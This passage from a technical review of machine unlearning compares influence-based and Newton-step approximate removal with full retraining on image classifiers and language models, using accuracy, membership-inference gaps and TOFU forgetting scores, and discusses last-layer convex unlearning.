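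The experiment removed a random 5% of the samples from six models and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the gaps to retraining in percentage points. The attack predicts whether a removed sample was in the training data.

| Network and data | Gap in test accuracy | Gap in attack success | Time for update | Time to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 13 s | 414 s |
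| LeNet5, SVHN | 0.1 | 2.5 | 10 s | 822 s |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 20.1 | 19 s | 424 s |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 0.7 | 3.1 | 12 s | 575 s |
| Multilayer perceptron, shopping records | 0.2 | 8.2 | 2 s | 138 s |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 2.9 | 23.6 | 16 s | 747 s |

The third row shows why test accuracy is a poor substitute for approximation error. The updated and retrained networks differ by less than half a point in accuracy, but the attack's success on the removed images differs by 20 points. Since all six tests removed the same share of the data, they don't show how the gaps grow with k.

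Keeping an approximate inverse Hessian did not clearly help. A method that replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix took 3,078 seconds on the same ResNet18, about seven times as long as retraining, and left an attack gap of 25 points.

Wu and colleagues tested another indirect use of influence in September 2026. They estimate the product of the inverse Hessian and the forget set's gradient, change the training images so that training on them should move the parameters in that direction, and then continue training briefly. Their main test removed 5,000 random images from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows results for one random seed, using the version of the influence-based method that came closest to retraining. SalUn and AMUN are existing unlearning methods that don't rely on influence estimates.

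| Model | Accuracy on removed images | Test accuracy | Membership score | Average gap to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.6% | 94.4% | 12.4 | 0 |
| Influence-derived images | 100.0% | 94.5% | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| SalUn | 99.0% | 94.3% | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| AMUN | 99.7% | 93.5% | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The last column averages the gaps in the membership score and in accuracy on the removed, retained and test images. When images are removed at random, the retrained network is about as accurate on them as on test images, because it was trained on neither and both come from the same source. Unlearning should therefore lower accuracy on the removed images by about five points here, not to zero. Simply raising the loss on the removed images reduced accuracy on them to 20%, but test accuracy also fell to 20%.

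The influence-based method failed Wu and colleagues' test for direct removal with all three seeds. It changed the average gap by −0.01 to +0.06 compared with the same procedure on unchanged images, so the influence calculation contributed almost nothing. Before the test, they had corrected an error in the code, which computed changes for cropped and flipped images but applied them to the originals. The result doesn't rule out that influence updates made directly to the parameters could work. A second test removed 10,000 of 100,000 images from a VGG-19 network, but inconsistent image preprocessing made the comparison for direct removal inconclusive.

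There is even less evidence from language models about how error depends on k. *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) edits selected weight matrices by solving a least-squares problem with a penalty. The solution is exact, but it targets an output that makes the unwanted words less likely, not the output of a retrained model. The paper tests the method on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. One measure of forgetting is 1 minus the overlap between the model's answers and the original ones.

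| Authors removed | Model | Forgetting, retrained | Forgetting, edited | Utility, retrained | Utility, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Llama 2, 7B | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10% | Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The edited models forget more than the retrained ones, which improves their benchmark scores but would count as error in a comparison with retraining. The overshoot is smaller at 10%, but the two rows use different models, so the change can't be attributed to the size of the forget set. Batorski and colleagues also show that one example's share of the edit shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the forget set, but this doesn't show how far the edit is from retraining.

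### Training only the last layer

The convex theory still applies to a network if its lower layers stay fixed and only the last, linear layer is trained on the data. With a logistic loss and a penalty, training that layer is the regularised regression of the earlier sections, with the lower layers' outputs as inputs. Retraining means fitting that regression again, so it has a single result.

The lower layers must not contain information about the forget set. Guo and colleagues ensured this in 2020 by training them on other data or with differential privacy. Hu and colleagues also use a linear last layer, but they train the concept predictor below it on the same samples. Removing samples therefore changes the last layer's inputs as well as its training set. They add a second correction for the changed inputs, but this correction uses the estimated concept predictor, so any error in that estimate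 carries over.

Suppose the last layer of a two-class classifier has 512 inputs and is fitted to 50,000 samples, and 5,000 of those samples are then removed at random. Rubinstein and Hopkins' rates, without their constants, give a relative error of about 11% for the influence estimate and 3% for the Newton step. These figures assume the rates hold for real features and for larger d and k than the proofs allow.
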